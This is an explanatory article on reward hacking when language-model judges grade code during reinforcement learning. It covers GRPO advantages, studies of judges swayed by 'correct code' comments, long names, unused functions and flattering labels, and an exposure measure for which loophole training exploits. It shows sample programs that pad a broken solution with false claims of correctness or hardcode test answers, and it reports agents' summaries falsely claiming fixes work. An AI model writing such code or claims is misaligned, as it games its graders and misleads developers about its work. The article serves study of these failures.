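# Reward hacking through code length and appearance when language models grade code, and how running the code counters it

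## How reinforcement learning for code works and what grades the programs

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training raises its score without doing the intended task any better. It matters for language models that write code because developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every program the model produces. Some graders run the program and check what happens, while others are language models that only read its text. A grader that only reads can give high scores to broken programs because they are long, confidently commented or apparently sophisticated, and training can then teach the model being trained to write code that looks good but doesn't work. Running the code removes much of this problem but introduces others.

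### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several attempts at a programming task. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. A grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor research team, 2026) describes training a commercial coding model in much the same way.

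Nobody has to show the policy a correct program. In this phase it learns about good code through the reward, so what it learns depends heavily on the grader. Grading each output also has to take little compute, because there are so many of them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for mathematics, code and logic, by sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that made more than five million outputs to grade.

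The traditional automatic grader for code is the unit test, which runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. DeepSeek-AI graded competition code this way, using a suite of predefined test cases. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call training on unit-test results a standard recipe and compare two ways of turning the results into a reward. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes three of four gets 0.75.

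Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did not reliably help in controlled runs, though it should help on hard problems, where no attempt passes every test and the binary reward is always 0. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 46.4% of held-out problems in one attempt after training with the binary reward and 44.2% after training with the pass-rate reward. Part of the explanation is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A shortcut fitted to the supplied tests can score high, while a sound program with one mistake can score low.

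### From reward to update

A reward of 0.75 means little by itself. If every other attempt at the task got 1, it is a bad result, and if the others got 0 it is a good one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, builds this comparison into the training. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

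$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the number sets how hard the update pushes.

In a group of eight programs of which the grader accepts two, the accepted programs get reward 1, the other six get 0, and the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5, so the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, is √(1.5/7), about 0.463. An accepted program therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.463, about +1.62, and a rejected one −0.25 / 0.463, about −0.54. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the general form for an accepted output in a group of eight as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q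 is the share accepted. With one acceptance in eight the advantage rises to about +2.47, and with six in eight it falls to +0.54. The rarer acceptance is within a group, the more strongly training reinforces each accepted program, even if the grader was wrong to accept it.

In *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same advantage. If an accepted program contains a needless comment, the comment gets the same +1.62 as the line that solved the problem. The pushes up and down on such comments roughly cancel over many groups if the comments appear equally often in accepted and rejected programs, but not if the grader accepts commented programs a little more often.

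When all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Near-ties are more troublesome. Suppose all eight programs are correct and a grader scores six of them 0.90 and two of them 0.91, perhaps because it slightly favours longer variable names. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference, so the advantages are again +1.62 and −0.54, as if two programs had worked and six had failed. Cursor's team leave this division out of the textbook formula above because they found that it massively upweights small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Without it, the advantages in this example would be +0.0075 and −0.0025.

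### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Developers want programs that do what the user meant, but no grader can measure that directly, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as a test result or a judge's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the proxy the proxy gap. They say reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score high on the proxy and worse on the true objective. For code, it is useful to include the milder case in which quality stays the same, such as when a program earns more reward for its comments but behaves exactly as before.

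Early in training, a program's score and its quality usually rise together, because writing a better program is the easiest way to raise the score. Under stronger optimization they can diverge, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. When DeepSeek-AI trained against a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. That grader scored general conversation, so the episode is evidence that the two can diverge, but it is little evidence about the effects of comments or code length. In response, DeepSeek-AI kept learned graders away from reasoning tasks, including code, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

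A grader makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong program and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that both errors teach the policy something untrue. Reward hacking, however, depends on false positives. If one of the two accepted programs in the worked case is broken, it gets the same +1.62 as the one that works.

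### Why developers use judges

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends execution as the main reward for code generation wherever tests are available. Tests are often unavailable because good test suites and the environments to run them in take a lot of human work, and the tests that developers harvest from public repositories can be poor. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests for real bug reports are often too specific, so they reject valid fixes, and that some have nothing to do with the bug. A pass/fail result also cannot rank two programs that both pass, even if one is insecure, slow or unreadable.

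For some tasks, conventional tests can check very little. A web page can load without errors and still have an ugly layout or a broken animation. Human reviewers would notice, but they are slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it requires.

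Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that they prompt or train to grade outputs. The judge receives a program, criteria such as correctness or readability, and sometimes a reference solution. It may score one program, compare two, or rank a longer list. He et al. found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering up to August 2025, 27 of which dealt with generated code.

Developers can also train a reward model, usually on preferences between pairs of outputs, to produce a score for use as reward. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favor longer responses.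 A reward model trained this way learns from an LLM judge's preferences, so it can inherit any of the judge's biases that the developers don't correct for.

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a model that reads the full record of a coding agent's work on a bug and predicts YES for resolved or NO for unresolved. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both words, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. The training labels came from running tests, but the finished model doesn't run any code. Adding its score to a test-based reward raised the share of solved problems by 3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository issues, which shows that grading without execution has some value.

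But a judge that picks well among finished attempts can still fail as a training reward, because picking from a fixed set is easier than rewarding a policy that keeps changing. In the same work, two early versions of the judge were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards in training, one produced steady improvement and the other led to collapse. The failing version was worse at separating right from wrong across the whole range of attempts, and its scores matched the real chance of success less closely.

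SWE-RM uses execution-free grading, which judges a program from its text alone. Unit tests are a form of execution-based grading, which judges a program by what happens when it runs. *The Verification Horizon* describes the choice between graders as a trade-off. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. LLM judges are also easy to run at scale and check more of what the user wanted, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert human review has good coverage and is hard to game, but it isn't available at the scale of training.

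### Four programs for one task

For example, a task might ask for a program that returns the second largest distinct number in a list, or None if there is no such number. The developers might have three unit tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5, 5, 3] should give 3, and [7] should give None.

Program A sorts the list and takes the last item but one.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
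```

It works when the list has at least two numbers and they all differ. It crashes on [7], and it returns 5 on [5, 5, 3] because it counts the repeated 5 twice. The list [5, 5, 3] is a counterexample, a legal input on which a program gives a wrong result, and one counterexample is enough to prove a program wrong.

Program B is A in better clothes.

```python
# Robust, production-ready solution.
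# Correctly handles duplicates and all edge cases.

def _validate_numeric_values(candidate_values):
    """Check that every value is a number."""
    return all(isinstance(v, (int, float)) for v in candidate_values)

def _remove_duplicate_values(candidate_values):
    """Return the values without repetitions."""
    return list(dict.fromkeys(candidate_values))

def second_largest(input_number_sequence):
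    """Return the second largest distinct number, or None."""
    values_in_ascending_order = sorted(input_number_sequence)
    return values_in_ascending_order[-2]
```

The program never calls either helper function, including the one that would have fixed the bug, so B behaves the same as A on every list.

Program C is correct. It removes duplicates first and checks that two numbers remain.

```python
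def second_largest(xs):
    distinct = sorted(set(xs))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) >= 2 else None
```

Program D stores the answers to the three tests.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5, 5, 3): 3, (7,): None}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs))
```

For any other list it returns None, which is occasionally right by luck. On [1, 2] it is wrong.

### Three ways to fool a grader

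B differs from A only in its padding, text added to a program that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Padding increases code length, the size of the program itself. Response length is the size of everything the policy outputs, including reasoning and explanation. Padding can raise the reward only if the grader reads the code. A and B get identical results on the three unit tests, so under tests alone the comments and helpers add no reward. Code length and response length are not always easy to separate in practice. Cursor's team saw their model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments during training, which lengthens the program whether or not it impresses a judge.

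A model can produce attractive but broken output to exploit a grader that judges what a program displays. If the same task were a web page, it might have a neat input box and a polished button that does nothing when clicked. A screenshot would look finished, and removing every comment and unused function would not fix the button. The same page can also be padded with unnecessary code. The Qwen Team found that policies trained against judges of source code and still screenshots wrote increasingly verbose styling and script code to raise their scores.

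Program D games the tests by storing answers for inputs the policy has been able to learn. The grader runs the code on those inputs, so D passes all three tests. A policy with access to the test files may go further and edit them. Appearance plays no part in this, since D is short and plain and anyone who reads it can see the stored answers. Program B, by contrast, opens with a comment that it handles duplicates, but it fails the first time anyone runs it on [5, 5, 3].

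## What sways a language model that grades code by reading it

Programs A and B fail on the same lists, so a judge that measured only correctness would give them the same score. But B has comments that describe it as correct, longer variable names and two functions that it never calls. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added features like these to programs that they knew to be right or wrong, and found that LLM judges often changed their verdicts, though not always in the program's favour.

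### Six edits that leave behaviour unchanged

The programs were human submissions to the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a series of programming competitions. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), Moon and colleagues chose 200 problems and took one correct and one wrong submission for each, which made 2,000 programs. The wrong ones ran but gave wrong answers. After stripping out the original comments, the researchers made six edited versions of every program:

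- "Correct code": a comment with just those two words, at the top.
- Expert author: a comment that credits a skilled programmer, drawn from ten templates.
- Renamed variables: 24 random letters in place of each variable name.
- Misleading comments: two or three comments, written by another language model, that misdescribe what the code does.
- Beginner author: a comment that blames a novice and warns of mistakes.
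- Unused function: one function that the program never calls, taken from a correct solution to a different problem.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each judge read the task and one program, reasoned in writing, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The judges had no reference solution and could not run anything. The table gives the Python results for four of them. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs accepted (the false positive rate).

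| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| Expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
| Renamed variables | 87.3 / 44.6 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
| Misleading comments | 60.5 / 17.5 | 68.8 / 23.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
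| Beginner author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 81.6 / 43.2 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |

The two-word comment was the most effective way to get a program accepted. It raised acceptance of both correct and wrong programs for every judge in every language. The average increase across languages and both kinds of program was about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 for Llama 3.1 70B. Crediting the code to an expert had a much smaller effect, which is odd because the expert templates also include an assurance that the result is correct.

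Renaming variables made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, by an average of 4.3 points. In another test, with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, one-letter names made the judge slightly harsher, but longer names made it more lenient, and the effect increased with length up to 48 letters, the longest tested. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges read long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. Random names may also make bugs harder to find, and these judges may accept a program when they find nothing wrong. One of the published examples fits this second explanation, because the judge's reasoning about the code went wrong after the renaming. In the examples with a "correct code" or expert comment, the reasoning was sound but the verdict contradicted it.

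Misleading comments made judges harsher instead, by 15.3 points on average and in all but one case. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell from 85% to 60%. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to reject a working program. Attributing the code to a beginner also made judges harsher, by 5.6 points on average. These results confirm that the judges treated comments as evidence of what the code does, although a policy has no reason to learn edits that lower its score.

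Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust. Misleading comments shifted Llama 3.1 70B by 19.1 points and the 8B version by only 11.7. This comparison understates how easily the smaller model is swayed, because it accepted only 12% of correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. The "correct code" comment, which left it plenty of room to move, shifted the smaller model more than the larger one (28.7 points against 24.7).

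### How a small loss of accuracy hides many more false positives

Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect. On Python, GPT-4o accepted fewer programs of both kinds after the edit, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of both. Moon and colleagues suspect that two effects cancel out, because the extra function makes the program look more substantial but its irrelevance makes the code seem less coherent.

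The direction became clear with more functions, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, the only judge and language tested. Balanced accuracy in the table below is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected.

| Unused functions | Length of correct programs (unedited = 1) | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
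| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 36.5 | 71.6 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6 | 43.2 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8 | 39.7 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0 | 50.3 | 67.4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3 | 53.4 | 68.0 |

With eight unused functions, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%. Balanced accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. The reason is that padding raised acceptance of correct programs too, and balanced accuracy counts that as an improvement:

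$$\Delta\,\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{correct accepted} - \Delta\,\text{wrong accepted}}{2} = \frac{9.7 - 16.9}{2} = -3.6$$

If padding had raised the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs by 17 points each, balanced accuracy would not have changed. It can even rise when a judge accepts more incorrect programs. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's balanced accuracy on Python from 66% to 71%, because the judge had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment made it less strict. The comment also multiplied the judge's false positive rate by 2.5.

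So a developer who compares a judge's accuracy on padded and unpadded programs could easily miss the problem. Accuracy measures how well the judge separates correct programs from wrong ones, but a policy in training gains from anything that raises its chance of acceptance. Here, the judge accepted 36.5% of unpadded wrong programs and 79.7% of unpadded correct ones, a gap of 43 points. Adding eight unused functions to the wrong programs raised their acceptance rate by 17 points, about two fifths of that gap. The useful check is to pad the wrong programs and measure how the false positive rate changes.

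The experiment doesn't show whether length itself was responsible because, as Moon and colleagues point out, adding functions makes a program both longer and apparently more complex. Programs with two functions were hardly longer than those with one, and the judge didn't accept more of the wrong ones, which hints that length matters. But that is only one comparison, and the added functions were working code, which is more convincing padding than blank lines or repeated comments.

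### Writing tests without running them

In one experiment, having the judge reason through test cases made it stricter but less accurate. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the task description and then judge each Python program by reasoning through them. It accepted 63.8% of the unedited correct programs, down from 79.7%, and 30.3% of the wrong ones, down from 36.5%. Balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

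The tests protected against misleading comments, which now lowered acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. They protected much less against edits that a policy could use to raise its reward. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance by 8.1 points for correct programs and 6.7 for wrong ones, down from 8.4 and 11.7. Adding a single unused function still raised acceptance of wrong programs by 5.2 points.

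This is less surprising given that no code was run. When a unit test runs, the computer supplies the actual result, but in this experiment the language model supplied both the expected and actual results. Given program B, a judge might correctly write that [5, 5, 3] should give 3. It then has to work out what B returns, which is 5. However, according to B's first comment, the program handles duplicates, and it contains a function for removing them. A judge that relies on the comment will predict 3 and count the test as passed.

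Models of that generation were poor at writing down the expected result. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. For the unit tests, the judge saw a problem and two test cases and had to pick the one with the correct expected output. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model in Moon and colleagues' experiment, was right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even on the easiest fifth or so of these pairs, it was right only 65% of the time.

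Predicting what code will do when it runs is hard for newer models too. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which they predict a program's output for a given input. When the researchers changed the inputs, or rewrote the programs without changing their meaning, most models did a little worse and GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. Renaming variables or adding unused code also preserves a program's meaning, so these cosmetic changes could make a judge with this weakness mispredict a test result.

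Asking a model for more explanation doesn't reliably help either. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 tasks and asked five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whether each solution met its requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and propose a fix. Jin and Chen think such prompts push a model towards finding faults, which fits the stricter verdicts in the test-writing experiment. In training, these false rejections would penalize working programs rather than reward broken ones.

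### Claims of success outside the program

So far the misleading text has been inside the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) took pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, left the programs unchanged, and added notes about the answers to the judge's prompt. One note described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative.

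Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, largely followed the note. The note raised the model's accuracy from 61% to 93% when the correct program came first, but lowered it from 44% to 8% when the wrong program came first and got the flattering description. With the note, the model also repeated its verdict on a second run 86% of the time, up from 59%, so a developer who tested reliability by asking the model twice would have concluded that the note had improved it.

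The notes also swayed a much stronger judge, a GPT model whose version the paper doesn't name. Calling the correct program a refined revision and the other an unrefined draft raised accuracy on code generation from 80% to 89%. Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only with the favourable label on the correct program, so the result shows that the label sways the judge but not how often it would cause a mistake if placed on the wrong program. The effect was largest on difficult items, since a label can change few verdicts when the judge can already tell which program works. In code repair, the same label left accuracy on easy items at about 97% and raised it on hard ones from 66% to 84%.

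A label about length had the opposite effect, moving both judges away from the answer described as longer. When the notes called the correct program extended and highly detailed and the other concise and to the point, the GPT judge's accuracy on code generation fell to 70%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's fell from 61% to 30%. This is weak evidence of how they would react to code that really is longer, since the programs hadn't changed and "concise, to-the-point" is a compliment. But it is a reason not to assume that any suggestion of length or detail will make a judge favor an answer.

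Coding agents supply flattering descriptions of their own work. An agent that fixes a bug leaves a record of its thoughts, the commands it ran and their output, followed by the final code change, called the patch. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read this record and predict whether the patch was correct, YES or NO, much as Shum and colleagues did for SWE-RM. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified with 26 attempts at each problem. The model picked a correct patch for 42.8% of problems using the full record, compared with 37.6% for a version trained on patches alone.

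Jain and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model relies on cues such as the agent's thoughts, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. This interpretation is only partly convincing, because the record also contains command output, which is legitimate evidence about whether a fix works. A third version, which appears to omit only the thoughts, still reached 41.4%, so the thoughts may account for only a small part of the difference.

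Jain and colleagues also give more direct evidence, from a failed fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, for which the model had wrongly predicted YES. They looked at the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input as it produces each word. The two passages with the most attention were both the agent's own summaries, which claimed that the fix worked and handled edge cases. High attention doesn't prove that a passage caused the verdict, and they show only one case. Still, the agent's claim about edge cases is nearly the same as the comment at the top of program B, and the verdict was wrong in the same way. Jain and colleagues responded by combining the model with tests.

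A developer could instead delete the comments and summaries before the judge sees them. Jiang and colleagues tried this on code generation with 12 judges. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the complete response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed as well. Honest comments evidently help a judge a little. But the models that wrote these answers had not trained against the judges, so training had not rewarded them for writing misleading comments. Once a model does train against a judge, deleting the comments might be worth losing one or two points of accuracy. Long variable names and unused functions would still remain in the code.

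### Some judges prefer shorter answers

Most direct measurements of length bias come from subjects other than code, and they disagree about its direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the wordier correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

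None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewarded length rather than correctness. It did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. DeepSeek-AI balanced response lengths in its preference data for the same purpose. These results are a good reason to test a reward model afterwards for bias toward short answers as well as long ones.

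Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each new activation h before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers, whichever kind the gap favored, without lowering accuracy on ordinary answers. It has not been tested on padded code.

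LLM judges' response to length also differs by model family. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of general text answers. In each pair, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts out of 50, but the difference between Claude and Llama is large.

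Formatting mattered more than length in the same study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

Studies may disagree about length partly because they lengthen answers in different ways. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared statements with and without an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version in every pair. When the addition was obvious filler, the same judge marked the longer version down. Moon and colleagues' unused functions are closer to the authoritative clause, because each is a competent solution to some other problem. If this explanation is right, a policy would gain from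 padding that looks like substance but not from obvious filler.

### What has changed with newer judges

Moon and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and early 2025, which were weak by later standards. On CodeJudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59% across the three tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 82%. This kind of reasoning mattered more than size or specialised training. Qwen3-8B, which also reasons first, scored 66%, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained specifically as a judge scored 56%.

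If cosmetic cues matter most when a judge can't tell which program works, stronger judges should be harder to sway. But the reasoning judges had limits too. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. On the hardest code generation pairs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 62% of the time. Low scores on these pairs are partly expected, because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair wrong. But these are also the pairs on which a comment or a label could most easily change the verdict.

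*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the preference for whichever answer comes first or second had nearly gone in five LLM judges from that year. All five still had a verbosity bias, and an answer's tone and appeals to authority still affected them. The study counts how often an edit flips a verdict, so the verbosity result doesn't by itself mean that the judges favour longer answers.

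Other 2026 measurements are more reassuring. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the frontier models among the fifteen judges were close to neutral about the empty clause. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose models include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found scores below 0.011 for all of them. The researchers warn against generalising from their one prompt and one measure of length. GPT-4o-mini had the largest bias of the 21 judges, a negligible 0.010, yet it chose the authoritative-sounding clause every time in the other study. A low score on one test of verbosity bias is therefore weak evidence that a judge will resist a different kind of padding.

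Nobody seems to have tried Moon and colleagues' edits on the judges of 2026. The best of these judges would probably accept far fewer unedited wrong programs, and a comment reading "correct code" may no longer sway them much. Competent-looking code that does nothing is a harder test, and GPT-5.2's trouble with rewritten programs in CRUXEval suggests that newer models could still fail it.

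## How training turns a judge's bias into a learned habit

Training can teach a policy to exploit a judge's bias only if the policy sometimes writes programs that trigger it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more wrong programs once they contained several unused functions, but a policy that never wrote unused functions would never receive the extra rewards. So a developer can't tell from a list of a judge's weaknesses which ones a policy will learn to use.

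### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues predict this with a quantity they call exposure, which a developer can measure before training starts:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

The expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs per training step, or exposure, is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of outputs the policy produces per step, p is the share that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. In one run with 256 outputs per step, one pattern made up 2.13% of outputs and the judge wrongly accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge wrongly accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but that pattern made up only 0.59% of outputs, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, even though the second had the higher false positive rate.

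In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, solved math problems with whole-number answers, and a judge compared each answer with a reference. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model almost never wrote these by itself, doing so in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted every one of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They changed which patterns got which percentage between runs so that the most deceptive patterns were not always the most common.

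The researchers then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges. The judge supplied the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it and were wrong but accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in only 6, and the highest starting frequency in only 2. The policy never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, and it learned to exploit patterns with higher exposure sooner. The three control runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation, and neither did any run with xVerify, a small specialised judge that accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%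 of problems.

The false positive rate is still worth measuring by itself. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs were compared, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy identified the exploited pattern only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Two judges had balanced accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% on the policy's normal answers. With the same starting policies and hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run.

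Blocking a single loophole helped little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited, the policy exploited another one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that fooled the judge more reliably. By then most outputs in a group already used the first exploit, so only outputs that the judge accepted even more often could get a positive advantage.

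### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues' runs included 12 pairs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set alone, and in the other five it did not exploit the judge on either set.

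GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so an exploit may be the only accepted output in its group of eight. Its advantage is then +2.47, compared with +0.54 when six of the eight are accepted. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a typical accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard set and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy set.

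Easy problems also make a rejected exploit more costly. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability a, and accepts a share q of all outputs, then the pattern's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that fools the judge half the time gains 0.75 on average when q is 0.2. When q is 0.65, it loses 0.31 on average because honest attempts do better. The same pattern can therefore become more common on hard problems and less common on easy ones.

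Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor's team does, would shrink this difference only slightly. Accepted exploits would then have advantages of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. Part of the difference between the sets may also be due to the different mixtures of sources that the hard and easy problems came from.

### Habits that accompany good work

The 14 patterns all replaced a real answer, but comments and helper functions can accompany one, so training can spread them even if the grader has no bias. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a toy setting where a policy picks one of 16 actions for each of 512 prompts and GRPO rewards only the quality of the action. A trait spread if it was more common among good actions and declined if it was more common among bad ones. By the same logic, if a policy's working programs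 contain more comments than its broken ones, comments will spread even when unit tests provide the reward. More comments late in training therefore don't prove that a judge rewards them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the judge does reward the habit. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

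$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Nobody can observe these parts separately with an ordinary judge, so the researchers built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores the output normally, a second checks for a chosen feature, and the policy's reward is the normal score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The normal score, which they call the clean reward, stands in for true quality.

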